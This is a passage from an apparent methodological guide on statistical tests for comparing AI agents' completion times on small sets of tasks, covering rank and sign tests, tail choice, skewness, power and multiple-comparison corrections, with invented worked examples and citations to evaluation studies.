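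On very short tasks, a few seconds of overhead can greatly change the ratio between two agents' times. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports its agent's speed as a multiple of a baseline's. On a set of mathematical word problems, the original logs had left out two of the agent's steps. These steps took 3.6 seconds per problem when rerun on 20 problems, and adding this time cut the speedup from 8.2 times to 5.2 times. Those figures imply that the baseline took about 51 seconds per problem and the agent about 6 before the correction. The time saved per problem fell by a much smaller proportion, from about 45 seconds to about 41.

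### Sign-flip, Wilcoxon and sign tests

Three common alternatives don't require the paired differences to be normally distributed. Each assumes that, if the new agent had no advantage, a difference would be as likely to be positive as negative.

The sign-flip test keeps the size of every difference and varies only the signs. Eight differences can have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of plus and minus signs. The evaluator calculates the mean for every pattern and counts how many are at least as favourable to the new agent as the real one. Since the number of tasks is fixed, the sum works just as well as the mean, and the real sum is −166. Five patterns reach it:

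- all eight differences negative (−186)
- only the 5-second difference positive (−176)
- only the 6-second difference positive (−174)
- only the 9-second difference positive (−168)
- only the 10-second difference positive, which is what happened (−166)

The one-tailed p-value is 5/256, or 0.020. A computer can list every pattern for small groups and draw a random sample of patterns for larger ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists every pattern for up to 20 tasks (about a million patterns) and draws 100,000 at random for its set of 36 tasks. The test is also easy to adapt to related tasks. *FDE-Bench* flips all the differences in a family together, which leaves 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns for its 14 families. In one comparison of two models, 24 of those patterns were at least as extreme as the real result, giving a two-tailed p-value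 of 0.0015.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The 5-second difference gets rank 1 and the 110-second difference gets rank 8. The only positive difference, 10 seconds, has rank 4, so the positive ranks add up to 4. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, seven give a total of 4 or less, so the p-value is 7/256, or 0.027. The p-value would be the same if the saving on task 8 were 21 seconds or 1,000 seconds, because the test uses only the ranks and signs.

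The sign test counts the tasks on which the new agent was faster and ignores the size of the differences. The new agent was faster on seven of the eight tasks. If each outcome were a fair coin toss, the chance of it being faster on seven or more would be 9/256, or 0.035.

The table compares the one-tailed p-values of all four tests. The last column leaves out task 8.

| Test | Seconds | Log ratios | Seconds, without task 8 |
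|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.079 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Sign-flip | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| Sign test | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.063 |

The last column shows that dropping task 8, the new agent's best result, weakens the evidence in three of the tests but more than halves the p-value of the t-test. This happens because a single huge saving raises the standard deviation along with the mean. If the new agent had saved 30 seconds on task 8 instead of 110, the t-test would have given a p-value of 0.018. As the saving on that one task grows without limit, t approaches −1 and the p-value rises towards 0.18.

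The sign-flip test also uses the mean, but it doesn't use a normal curve to estimate the spread. It treats the 110 seconds as fixed and measures only how surprising the signs are. The Wilcoxon test limits task 8 to the top rank, and the sign test counts it as one of seven wins.

Switching from seconds to log ratios changes the Wilcoxon result too, even though it is a rank test. The new agent was slower on one task. That slowdown is larger than three of the agent's time savings in seconds but smaller than all of them as a percentage, so its rank drops from 4 to 1. Only the sign test gives the same result on both scales.

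Lewis chose the sign test because the hypothesis, fixed in advance, was about which configuration did better on more tasks, and because the test doesn't require a normal or symmetric distribution. Lewis also reported average scores, which showed the size of the improvement. But the sign test itself ignores the size of each difference. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi (2003), in *A Note on the Effect of Skewness, Kurtosis, and Shifting*, point out that many textbooks recommend it whenever normality fails, which isn't always justified.

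For numerical scores on small AI evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilcoxon test. Neither it nor the t-test was clearly better in the paper's simulations. Both kept false positives under control and had good power, and the recommendation rests partly on the Wilcoxon test being slightly more cautious with few items. But to simulate two equal systems from real data, the study randomly swapped their scores on each item. This forces the differences to be symmetric, so that part of the simulation could not have revealed a problem caused by lopsided differences. This matters for speed comparisons because completion times are often lopsided.

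The original Wilcoxon test excludes ties, meaning tasks with a difference of exactly zero, and *MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did the same. Measured times rarely tie exactly unless both agents reach the time limit. The t-test keeps such a pair as a zero, but the Wilcoxon and sign tests usually drop it, which could leave only a few tasks in a long group with many timeouts.

### Why the choice has to come first

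The first two columns of the table contain p-values from 0.008 to 0.079, all computed from the same sixteen measured times. Even if each test is sound on its own, reporting only the smallest p-value raises the false-positive rate above 5%, just as searching for the best group boundary does.

ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics for clinical trials (Federal Register, 1998), tells researchers to specify any transformation, such as a logarithm, in the trial protocol and to give a reason for it. It recommends making this decision while designing the trial, using data from earlier ones. An evaluator can do the same with a pilot on tasks that won't be in the comparison. If the time saved in the pilot grows with task length, log ratios are the natural choice, provided that the evaluator wants to claim a proportional reduction in time.

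A study that fixes one main test can still run others. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* repeats each sign-flip test with the Wilcoxon test and treats a conclusion that holds under both as more credible. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) claims an improvement only if a sign-flip p-value is below 0.05 and a bootstrap confidence interval lies entirely above zero. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. With small samples it can be unreliable on its own, so requiring both results is sensible. Jarmak cites a reinforcement-learning experiment in which a bootstrap with fewer than ten runs had a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Requiring two tests to agree makes false positives rarer, but running two and choosing whichever gives the more favorable result makes them more common.

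The evaluator should check the logs for an extreme task like task 8. The baseline may have spent 100 seconds stuck on a pop-up, or the new agent may have a better method for that kind of task. The evaluator shouldn't delete the task just because it is extreme, especially since deletion can lower the p-value. Where the protocol has no rule for outliers, the Federal Register guideline calls for one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outlier's effect, with a discussion of any differences. For the eight tasks, the evaluator would report both p-values, 0.079 and 0.034.

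### One tail or two

For the eight tasks, the t-test on the times in seconds gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.079 and a two-tailed p-value of twice that, 0.158. If every difference had the opposite sign, so that the new agent was slower on average by the same amount, the two-tailed p-value would still be 0.158, but the one-tailed p-value would be 0.92.

The argument for a one-tailed test is that the question has a direction. A developer who will release the new agent only if it is faster will keep the old one if the new one is equally fast or slower. A false claim of "faster" is the only error that leads to a bad release, and a one-tailed test at 0.05 limits the chance of that error to 5%. The test is also more powerful. With eight tasks, the mean saving must be at least 0.67 standard deviations to be significant in a one-tailed test, and 0.84 in a two-tailed one. In larger samples, a one-tailed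 test needs about a fifth fewer tasks for the same 80% chance of detecting a true saving. Hales (2024) makes this argument to psychologists in *One-tailed tests*, but only for clearly preregistered tests, where researchers publicly record the direction before collecting the data.

The restriction matters because an evaluator can easily choose the direction after seeing the results. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, describe how a researcher with a two-tailed p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to quietly invent a prediction after the fact and report a one-tailed value of 0.04. Lakens (2016) notes that one-tailed tests have a reputation for this practice, but he favours them when the hypothesis is clearly directional and expects preregistration to make them respectable.

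Jarmak's rerun of two coding configurations on five tasks gave t = 2.41 with 4 degrees of freedom, which falls between the one-tailed threshold of 2.132 and the two-tailed threshold of 2.776. Jarmak used the two-tailed threshold and so did not find a significant difference. Switching to a one-tailed test would have lowered the p-value from about 0.07 to about 0.04 with no new data, even though most of the original lead had already disappeared in the rerun.

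A second objection is that a one-tailed test for a speedup cannot detect a slowdown. Ruxton and Neuhäuser, in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010), set two conditions for using a one-tailed test. Researchers should explain why they care more about an effect in one direction, and why they would treat a large effect in the other direction exactly like a small, inconclusive effect in the expected one. The second condition is hard to meet. If a new agent turned out to be 60% slower on long tasks, most developers would want to know why, rather than just report "no evidence of an improvement".

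A one-tailed test for improvement cannot distinguish harm from no effect. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 "skills", documents that tell a coding agent how to do a certain kind of job, on ten tasks each. Using a two-tailed sign-flip test, it found that four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. One of the harmful skills lowered the share of checks passed by 17 points because agents copied its templates even where they contradicted the task's instructions. A one-tailed test for improvement would have grouped both harmful skills with the 92.

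Hurlbert and Lombardi reject one-tailed tests almost entirely. In an earlier survey of two biology journals, they found one-tailed tests in more than 24% of the articles in one and more than 13% in the other, and judged that none of the hundreds of tests had a logical justification. Their position is tied to a broader view that researchers should stop using fixed significance thresholds and treat p-values as a graded measure of evidence. Without a threshold to cross, halving the p-value gains much less. They accept thresholds for industrial quality control, where a company takes one action if the p-value is low and another if it is high. A developer deciding whether to release an agent is in much the same position, but readers of a paper claiming that an agent is faster want to know whether it is faster or slower.

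The Federal Register guideline requires researchers to justify a one-tailed test in advance, and recommends setting its threshold at half the usual two-tailed level, so 0.025 instead of 0.05. The standard for declaring a new drug better is then the same with either kind of test, which removes both the incentive to switch to a one-tailed test and the gain in power. In the eight-task example, the t-test on log ratios (p = 0.013) and the sign-flip test in seconds (p = 0.020) would pass at 0.025, while the Wilcoxon test in seconds (p = 0.027) and the sign test (p = 0.035) would not.

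The choice between a one-tailed and a two-tailed test often doesn't affect the conclusion. Che and colleagues used one-tailed tests to compare agents with and without skills distilled from web guides, and their largest p-value across six Wilcoxon tests was 0.0009. Doubling it for a two-tailed test gives 0.0018, which is still well below 0.05. The choice matters mainly when the one-tailed p-value is between 0.025 and 0.05, as it often is in small timing comparisons.

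### When a few runs are very slow

Skewed data can also distort one-tailed t-tests, a problem that is less visible in two-tailed tests. Suppose the new agent is usually a little faster than the baseline but occasionally gets lost and takes several minutes longer. The paired differences then have a long tail on the positive side, which is called positive skewness. A distribution's skewness, γ, is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution.

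Skewness distorts t because the sample mean and standard deviation are no longer independent. If a small sample happens to contain no very slow run, its mean is too low and its standard deviation too small, which together give a large negative t. If it does contain one, both the mean and the standard deviation are high, which keeps t moderate. In *A Comparison Of Usual t-Test Statistic and Modified t-Test Statistics*, Lim and Lim (2016) show in simulations that t has a long left tail when the data have a long right tail. The left tail is the side that counts as "faster" here.

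An Edgeworth expansion, a standard way of correcting the normal approximation for skewness, gives the approximate size of the error. If two agents have the same average time, the probability that a one-tailed test at level α wrongly declares the new agent faster is about

α + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n).

Here z is the point that cuts off a proportion α of the normal curve (1.645 for 5%), and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point (0.103). With a skewness of 1 and ten tasks, the second term is 1 × 6.41 × 0.103 / (6 × 3.16), or about 0.035, so the false-positive rate is about 8.5% instead of the nominal 5%. The correction has the opposite sign in the other tail, so a test for "slower" would have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

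Lim and Lim simulated samples of ten from four distributions and counted how often a confidence interval missed the true mean on each side. A miss on one side is equivalent to a false positive in one tail. The table restates their results in terms of timing. Each rate should be 5%.

| Distribution | Skewness | Wrongly "faster" | Wrongly "slower" | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 5.0% and 5.0% |
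| Laplace | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% and 5.0% |
| Gamma | 2 | 13.0% | 1.5% | 12.0% and below zero |
| Gumbel | −1.14 | 2.9% | 8.9% | 1.0% and 9.0% |

The problem is skewness rather than extreme values as such, because the Laplace distribution causes no trouble even though it has more extreme values than the normal distribution, and it is symmetric. The formula predicts the rate well in the inflated tail but poorly in the other tail, where it gives an impossible negative rate at a skewness of 2.

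*An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test* credits Geary (1947) and Pearson and Please (1975) with showing that skewness affects the false-positive rate of one-sided tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, derived the same kind of correction for online experiments that compare two separate groups of users. They showed that the main errors in the two tails cancel when a two-tailed test adds them together, so the total false-positive rate can look fine even when one tail has far too many false positives and the other far too few.

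The cancellation is only approximate in small samples. In Lim and Lim's gamma samples, a two-tailed test at the 5% level produced false positives 10.6% of the time. The rate was 10.1% in the "faster" direction and 0.5% in the "slower" direction, when each should have been 2.5%. This imbalance therefore still affects an evaluator who runs a two-tailed test and then reports which agent won.

Gong and colleagues also found that the skewness of the comparison disappears if the two groups are equally large and have the same variance and skewness. Similarly, paired differences are roughly symmetric if both agents get lost equally often and equally badly. The test is too lenient when the new agent has rare slow runs that the baseline doesn't have, and too cautious in the reverse case. In the eight-task example, the extreme value was a slow baseline run, the sample skewness was about −2, and the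 t-test on times in seconds gave the weakest evidence of all the tests.

Strong skewness can raise the false-positive rate far more than the formula suggests. For example, a new agent might save about 10 seconds, give or take a few, on 95% of tasks and lose 190 seconds on the other 5%, so that its average saving is zero. A random sample of ten tasks has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of the slower ones. The differences will then all be close to −10 seconds and the t-test will give a tiny p-value, so the false-positive rate is about 60%.

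The other tests don't solve this problem. The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests assume that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no advantage, and these differences aren't symmetric. The sign-flip test wrongly rejects in the same 60% of samples. The Wilcoxon and sign tests also reject when the sample contains exactly one slow task, with p-values of about 0.04 and 0.01, which raises their rejection rate to 91%. For the sign test, this isn't really an error, because the new agent is faster on most tasks, but it would be an error to conclude from the result that the agent saves time on average.

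Using log ratios changes what is being tested in a similar way. If every task takes the baseline 100 seconds, this agent's true time ratio is about 0.95. A test on log ratios that finds the agent faster is correct about the ratio, but someone running hundreds of tasks would save no time.

The evaluator also cannot rely on the sample to reveal the problem. The skewness calculated from ten values can never exceed 2.67, while the true skewness in this example is about 4. The misleading samples contain no slow runs, and the evaluator would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. Averaging several runs per task helps if the agent gets stuck at random, but not if it always gets stuck on certain tasks. The best protection is evidence from outside this group of tasks, such as logs from a pilot or from everyday use, which can show how often the new agent gets stuck and how much time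 it loses when it does.

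## What a small group of tasks can show

Sorting tasks by length leaves few tasks in each group. A benchmark of 45 tasks gives three groups of 15, and failed runs can cut the long group to a handful. A t-test will return a p-value from as few as two paired differences, but what it can detect depends on how large the average saving is compared with its variation from task to task. Statisticians express this as a standardised effect, d_z:

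d_z = mean saving / standard deviation of the paired differences.

If the differences follow a normal curve, a d_z of 0.5 means the new agent is faster on 69% of tasks. A d_z of 0.8 corresponds to 79%, and a d_z of 2 to 98%. The eight invented tasks in the previous section have a d_z of 0.56 when the differences are measured in seconds.

### Whether a t-test works with a handful of tasks

Sidney Siegel argued in the 1950s that researchers with samples as small as six should avoid the t-test unless they know the exact shape of the population distribution, because so few values are not enough to check the test's assumptions. *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) reports 100,000 simulations for each setting, with samples of two, three or five values drawn from a normal distribution. A paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences, so the one-sample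 results apply directly to paired task times. The table gives the share of samples with a two-tailed p-value below 0.05.

| True d_z | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no difference) | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 17.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 47.2% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 90.8% | 100% |

In the first row, the false-positive rate is correct even with two tasks. William Gosset designed the t-test for samples this small, and in 1908 he checked it on 750 groups of four drawn from the body measurements of 3,000 criminals. A t-test on a small sample is therefore valid if its assumptions hold.

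The other rows show that with three tasks, the test misses a d_z of 2 more than half the time, although an agent with that advantage is faster on nearly every task. Pairing helps by making d_z larger. De Winter also simulated three pairs of measurements whose means lay two standard deviations apart, and power passed 80% only when the correlation within pairs was above 0.8. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.63 times that of the measurements, which raises d_z from 2 to 3.2.

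Siegel's objection still matters when the differences are skewed, and a handful of tasks can easily fail to reveal the skew. On a strongly skewed distribution, de Winter's one-sample test gave false positives in 15.3% of samples of three, and the rate was only slightly lower, at 13.9%, even with samples of fifteen. De Winter's defence of tiny samples therefore holds only if the evaluator has other reasons to believe the differences are roughly normal.

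### The smallest p-value a test can reach

In the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests, the smallest possible one-tailed p-value for n tasks is 1/2ⁿ, because the most favourable result, a win on every task, is one of 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. This minimum is 0.125 for three tasks, 0.0625 for four and 0.031 for five. With four tasks, the p-value cannot reach 0.05, whatever the times. With five, it can, but only if the new agent wins on all of them. If the new agent is slower on one task, even by a tenth of a second, the p-value is at least 0.0625. A two-tailed test doubles the smallest possible p-value, so it needs at least six tasks to reach 0.05.

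The t-test has no such minimum p-value. If a new agent saves 10, 11 and 12 seconds on three tasks, the one-tailed t-test gives a p-value of 0.0014 and the sign-flip test gives 0.125. The t-test's much smaller value depends on the assumption that savings so close together came from a normal distribution with a small spread. Without that assumption, the evidence is that the new agent was faster on all three tasks, which would happen one time in eight if a coin toss decided which agent was faster on each task.

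### How many tasks a saving needs

The next table shows how a one-tailed t-test at the 0.05 level performs in groups of different sizes. The second column is the smallest observed d_z that is significant. The third is the distance from the mean saving to either end of its 95% confidence interval, in standard deviations. The last three columns give the power for different true values of d_z.

| Tasks | Smallest significant d_z | 95% interval (±) | Power, d_z = 0.3 | Power, d_z = 0.5 | Power, d_z = 0.8 |
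|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 14% | 24% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 19% | 36% | 65% |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 29% | 58% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 48% | 85% | over 99% |

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. For a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level, the number of tasks this takes is about

n = 6.18 / d_z² + 1.4,

rounded up. A d_z of 0.8 needs 12 tasks, 0.5 needs 27 and 0.3 needs 71. A two-tailed test needs 15, 34 and about 90. Halving the standardised effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks, so a group of ten or fifteen is adequate only for savings that are large compared with their variation.

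To use the formula, an evaluator needs a standard deviation and a saving worth detecting. A pilot on tasks outside the comparison can supply the standard deviation, ideally one for each length group. Suppose ten pilot tasks give a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and a saving of 15 seconds would justify releasing the new agent. Then d_z is 0.5, and the formula gives 27 tasks. But ten tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 21 to 55 seconds, so the comparison could need anywhere from 14 to 84 tasks. A cautious evaluator could plan with a value towards the upper end, such as the 80% upper confidence limit of 39 seconds, which gives 43 tasks.

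The pilot's mean saving is a poor basis for deciding what saving the test should be able to detect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that effects estimated from small preliminary samples are noisy, and that those interesting enough to follow up are probably overestimates. They also object to planning around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller still. That objection matters less for a release decision, because a developer who has no use for a saving below 15 seconds loses little by failing to detect one of 8 seconds.

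Sometimes the number of tasks is fixed because long tasks are expensive to build. The evaluator can then calculate, before running anything, the smallest time saving the test is likely to detect. With ten tasks and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the test has 80% power only for savings of about 26 seconds or more. If nobody expects a saving that large, the evaluator should find more tasks, reduce the noise with repeated runs, or present the comparison as exploratory.

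### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", the power the test would have if the observed saving and standard deviation were the true ones. They then blame the result on the experiment's low power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed".

For a given number of tasks, observed power depends only on the p-value. The eight invented tasks gave t = −1.58 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.079, and any eight tasks with that p-value have an observed power of 41%. A result exactly at the 0.05 threshold has an observed power of just over 50%, so every non-significant result looks underpowered, even when the two agents are equally fast.

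A confidence interval shows which savings the data rule out. For the eight tasks, the 95% interval runs from 52 seconds faster to 10 seconds slower. This range includes both no saving and a worthwhile saving of 15 seconds, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent is useful.

### Why a significant saving is often too large

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With eight tasks, only an observed d_z of at least 0.67 is significant, so if the true d_z is 0.3, every significant estimate of the advantage is more than twice the true value.

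The saving in seconds is also inflated in significant results. Suppose the true saving is 12 seconds and the standard deviation is 40 seconds. About 19% of eight-task experiments will find a significant advantage, and the measured saving in those will average about 30 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds in the other 81%. The average over all the experiments is correct, but a developer who announces only significant results will report about two and a half times the true saving, on average.

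Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. For two-tailed tests of normally distributed estimates, they find a ratio of only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. A large sample doesn't prevent this if the effect is tiny. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research suggests that any real difference is well below one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

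Gelman and Carlin recommend doing this calculation after a study as well as before it. Unlike observed power, it uses an assumed true effect from outside the study. If earlier agents with similar shortcuts saved about 10% of the time, and eight tasks now show a significant saving of 40%, the evaluator can work out how often a true saving of 10% would produce such a result. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, later wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found that surprising, given how firmly the original paper recommends the calculation. They disagree about whether the calculation should be routine. Either way, selecting results by their p-values exaggerates effects on average, because it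 favours large estimates.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true, as Button, Ioannidis and colleagues stress in *Power failure*, their study of neuroscience. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 new agents on eight tasks each. Half have a true d_z of 0.3 and half have no advantage. The tests will detect about 95 of the 500 faster agents and wrongly flag 25 of the others, so about one significant result in five will be false. With 71 tasks each, the tests would detect 400 and still wrongly flag 25, so about one significant result in seventeen would be false.

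Button and colleagues reported a median statistical power of 21% across 49 meta-analyses. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the 730 underlying studies and found that power varied so much between subfields that a single median was misleading. The same caution applies to agent evaluations, because ten tasks may be enough for one comparison and far too few for another.

### Evidence from AI benchmarks

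Recent studies of how many tasks an AI evaluation needs deal mostly with pass-or-fail results, so their numbers usually don't apply to completion times, though their reasoning often does.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the most common error bar, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method assumes that averages are approximately normal, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for large samples. They simulated models with known accuracy on 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model got every question right, the interval had zero width, implying no uncertainty. In paired comparisons of two models with few questions, intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods they tried also contained the true difference much less often than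 they should. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption about which accuracies are plausible, and decline to name a sample size above which the usual method is safe.

Completion times rarely produce a zero-width interval, because savings are almost never identical on every task. The multiplier of 1.96 is still too small for a small group. Even if the savings are normally distributed, an interval calculated with it contains the true average saving only 88% of the time with five tasks and 91% with eight. The t distribution gives the correct multipliers, which are 2.78 for five tasks and 2.36 for eight.

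*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) calculated the power of a paired suite that had already run. The suite used 60 tasks from each of two benchmarks to test software that checks an AI model's answers and sometimes replaces them. A paired test of pass-or-fail results uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Even if all the changes are in the same direction, at least six tasks have to change for a two-tailed p-value below 0.05, the same minimum as for the sign-flip test. If the software truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, the suite had a 7.9% chance of detecting the gain. The chance rose to 56.3% for a 10-point gain and 90.3% for a 15-point gain. Detecting a 5-point gain reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

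One of the benchmarks could not have shown a significant improvement, because the unaided model got only 4 of 60 mathematics problems wrong. Even fixing all four would have given a p-value of 0.125. The checking software never replaced an answer on that benchmark, so the comparison did not test the software.

Sixty timed tasks usually provide more information than this, because two agents' times almost always differ. A 5-point gain with no losses corresponds to a d_z of only 0.23, and a 15-point gain to 0.42. An agent that is a little faster on most tasks can easily have a larger d_z than these. But Sethi's warning applies to a feature that acts on only a few tasks. If an agent's shortcut works on 3 of 15 long tasks, the other 12 differences are mostly noise. Sethi recommends reporting how often the mechanism under test acted, which an evaluator can count from the logs for each length group.

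Large benchmarks can be too small as well. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, defines a resolution ratio, q = N/N*, where N is the number of questions in the benchmark and N* is the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equals the observed one. For a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level,

N* = (2.80 × standard deviation of the paired differences / observed gap)².

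A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to reliably detect a gap of that size. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard. On another, it was below 1 for 4 of 9 pairs of neighbouring models at the top, even though that leaderboard used 12,032 questions. The number of pairs rose from 4 to 6 when the analysis allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

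The formula applies to times unchanged. For the eight invented tasks, N* = (2.80 × 37.1 / 20.75)², or about 25, so q is 0.32. Using the t distribution adds two or three tasks to this estimate. Since N* uses the observed gap, q has the same weakness as observed power, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison q contains no information beyond the p-value. It is useful because it translates the p-value into a number of tasks. One pair of models differed by 0.46 points with p = 0.049, which many readers would accept as a finding, but q was about one half. If the true gap were that size, a reliable test would need about twice as many questions. N* is a rough guide, because the true saving may be much smaller than the observed one.

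*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) measured how soon an evaluator could have stopped testing. It replayed finished benchmarks in random order and checked whether a partial run supported the same conclusion about two agents as the full run. A partial run counted as sufficient if it rarely gave wrong answers, covered every type of task and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, needed 15% of its 585 tasks. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25% of 278, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90% of about 500. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, too many comparisons remained undecided even at 95%. When only leads of more than 10 points counted, 35% of Lite's tasks were enough.

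These percentages describe how soon a partial run agrees with one finished benchmark, so they are not sample sizes for new tasks. A partial run has to match the full result as it approaches 100%, even if the full benchmark is a small sample of what agents do. *ParEvalLayer*, a follow-up study, also stopped runs on Terminal-Bench after a share of the total running time. Too many comparisons were still undecided after 95% of that time, though the measured outcome was again success rather than speed.

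Huang tested running the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it always missed some of the required task types and led to wrong conclusions about which agent was better. This matters for timing because short tasks are usually the cheap ones. An evaluator who starts with them and stops when the money runs out will have precise results for short tasks and almost none for long ones.

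### When the long group is not significant

When an agent's advantage is significant on short and medium tasks but not on long ones, the pattern often arises by chance, so it doesn't show that the advantage disappears as tasks get longer. Suppose the true standardised effect (d_z) is 0.5 in each of three groups of 15 tasks. Each test then has a 58% chance of a significant result, and all three are significant only about one time in five. In 14% of experiments, the short and medium groups are significant and the long group is not.

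Completion times tend to vary by more seconds on long tasks than on short ones. In this invented example, both groups have 15 tasks, and the new agent cuts the average time by 10% in each.

| Group | Baseline mean | Mean saving | Standard deviation | One-tailed p | 95% interval for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 s | 6 s | 8 s | 0.006 | 1.6 to 10.4 s |
| Long | 400 s | 40 s | 110 s | 0.09 | −21 to 101 s |

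The interval for the long tasks runs from a 5% slowdown to a 25% saving, so it is consistent with no saving, the same 10% saving as on short tasks, or a much larger one. Only a direct comparison of the two groups could show whether the saving changes with task length.

Two agents that get identical results on a small group of tasks may still differ in their true success rates. In one of Sethi's experiments, two versions of an agent succeeded and failed on the same runs, but the runs covered only 26 distinct tasks, so the data were still compatible with a true difference of up to 10.9 percentage points in success rate.

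To claim that the advantage has vanished on long tasks, an evaluator has to choose the smallest saving that would matter and show that the true saving is below it. Hoenig and Heisey point to equivalence testing, which does this. If a saving of 20 seconds would matter in the example and the standard deviation is 110 seconds, the evaluator would need about 190 long tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a saving when the new agent truly has no advantage. The evaluator has only 15, so the result for long tasks is inconclusive.

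## When to correct for testing several groups

A test on a small group can miss a real time saving, as may have happened with the long tasks in the last example. Testing several groups also makes a false positive more likely, because each extra test is another chance for an agent with no true advantage to look faster by luck.

If two agents are equally fast, a test at the 0.05 level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For m independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive, which statisticians call the familywise error rate, is therefore

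1 − (1 − α)ᵐ,

where α is the threshold for each test.

| Tests | Example | Familywise error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One group, one metric | 5% |
| 3 | Three length groups | 14% |
| 9 | Three groups, three metrics | 37% |
| 12 | Four groups, three metrics | 46% |

Tests on different length groups are close to independent because the groups contain different tasks. Tests on different metrics are correlated, since an agent that takes fewer steps usually also takes less time and costs less. If time, steps and cost were perfectly proportional, the nine tests would amount to three, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 14%. With ordinary positive correlations, the chance is between 14% and 37%.

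A stricter threshold lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but that chance still grows with the number of tests. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives figures for one-tailed tests at 0.025. The chance is about 5% with two independent measures of a drug's effect, 7% with three and 22% with ten. The guidance warns of the same inflation when researchers test several subgroups of patients and would accept a benefit in any one of them as proof that the drug works. Whether an evaluator needs a correction likewise depends on whether they would accept a difference in any one group of tasks as proof that one agent is faster, not only on how many groups they test.

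### Any group or every group

A claim that one agent is faster on at least one group needs a correction. If the agents are equally fast, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The claim that one agent is faster on every group doesn't need a correction, provided that the evaluator makes it only if every test passes. Berger (1980) proved this for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using the example of upholstery fabric with nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the 0.05 level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. The chance of accepting a fabric that falls short of a standard is still at most 5%.

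If the all-groups claim is false, the new agent has no advantage in at least one group, say the long tasks. The test on that group will be significant at most 5% of the time. The evaluator makes the claim only if every test is significant, so the chance of making it falsely is also at most 5%. This argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent.

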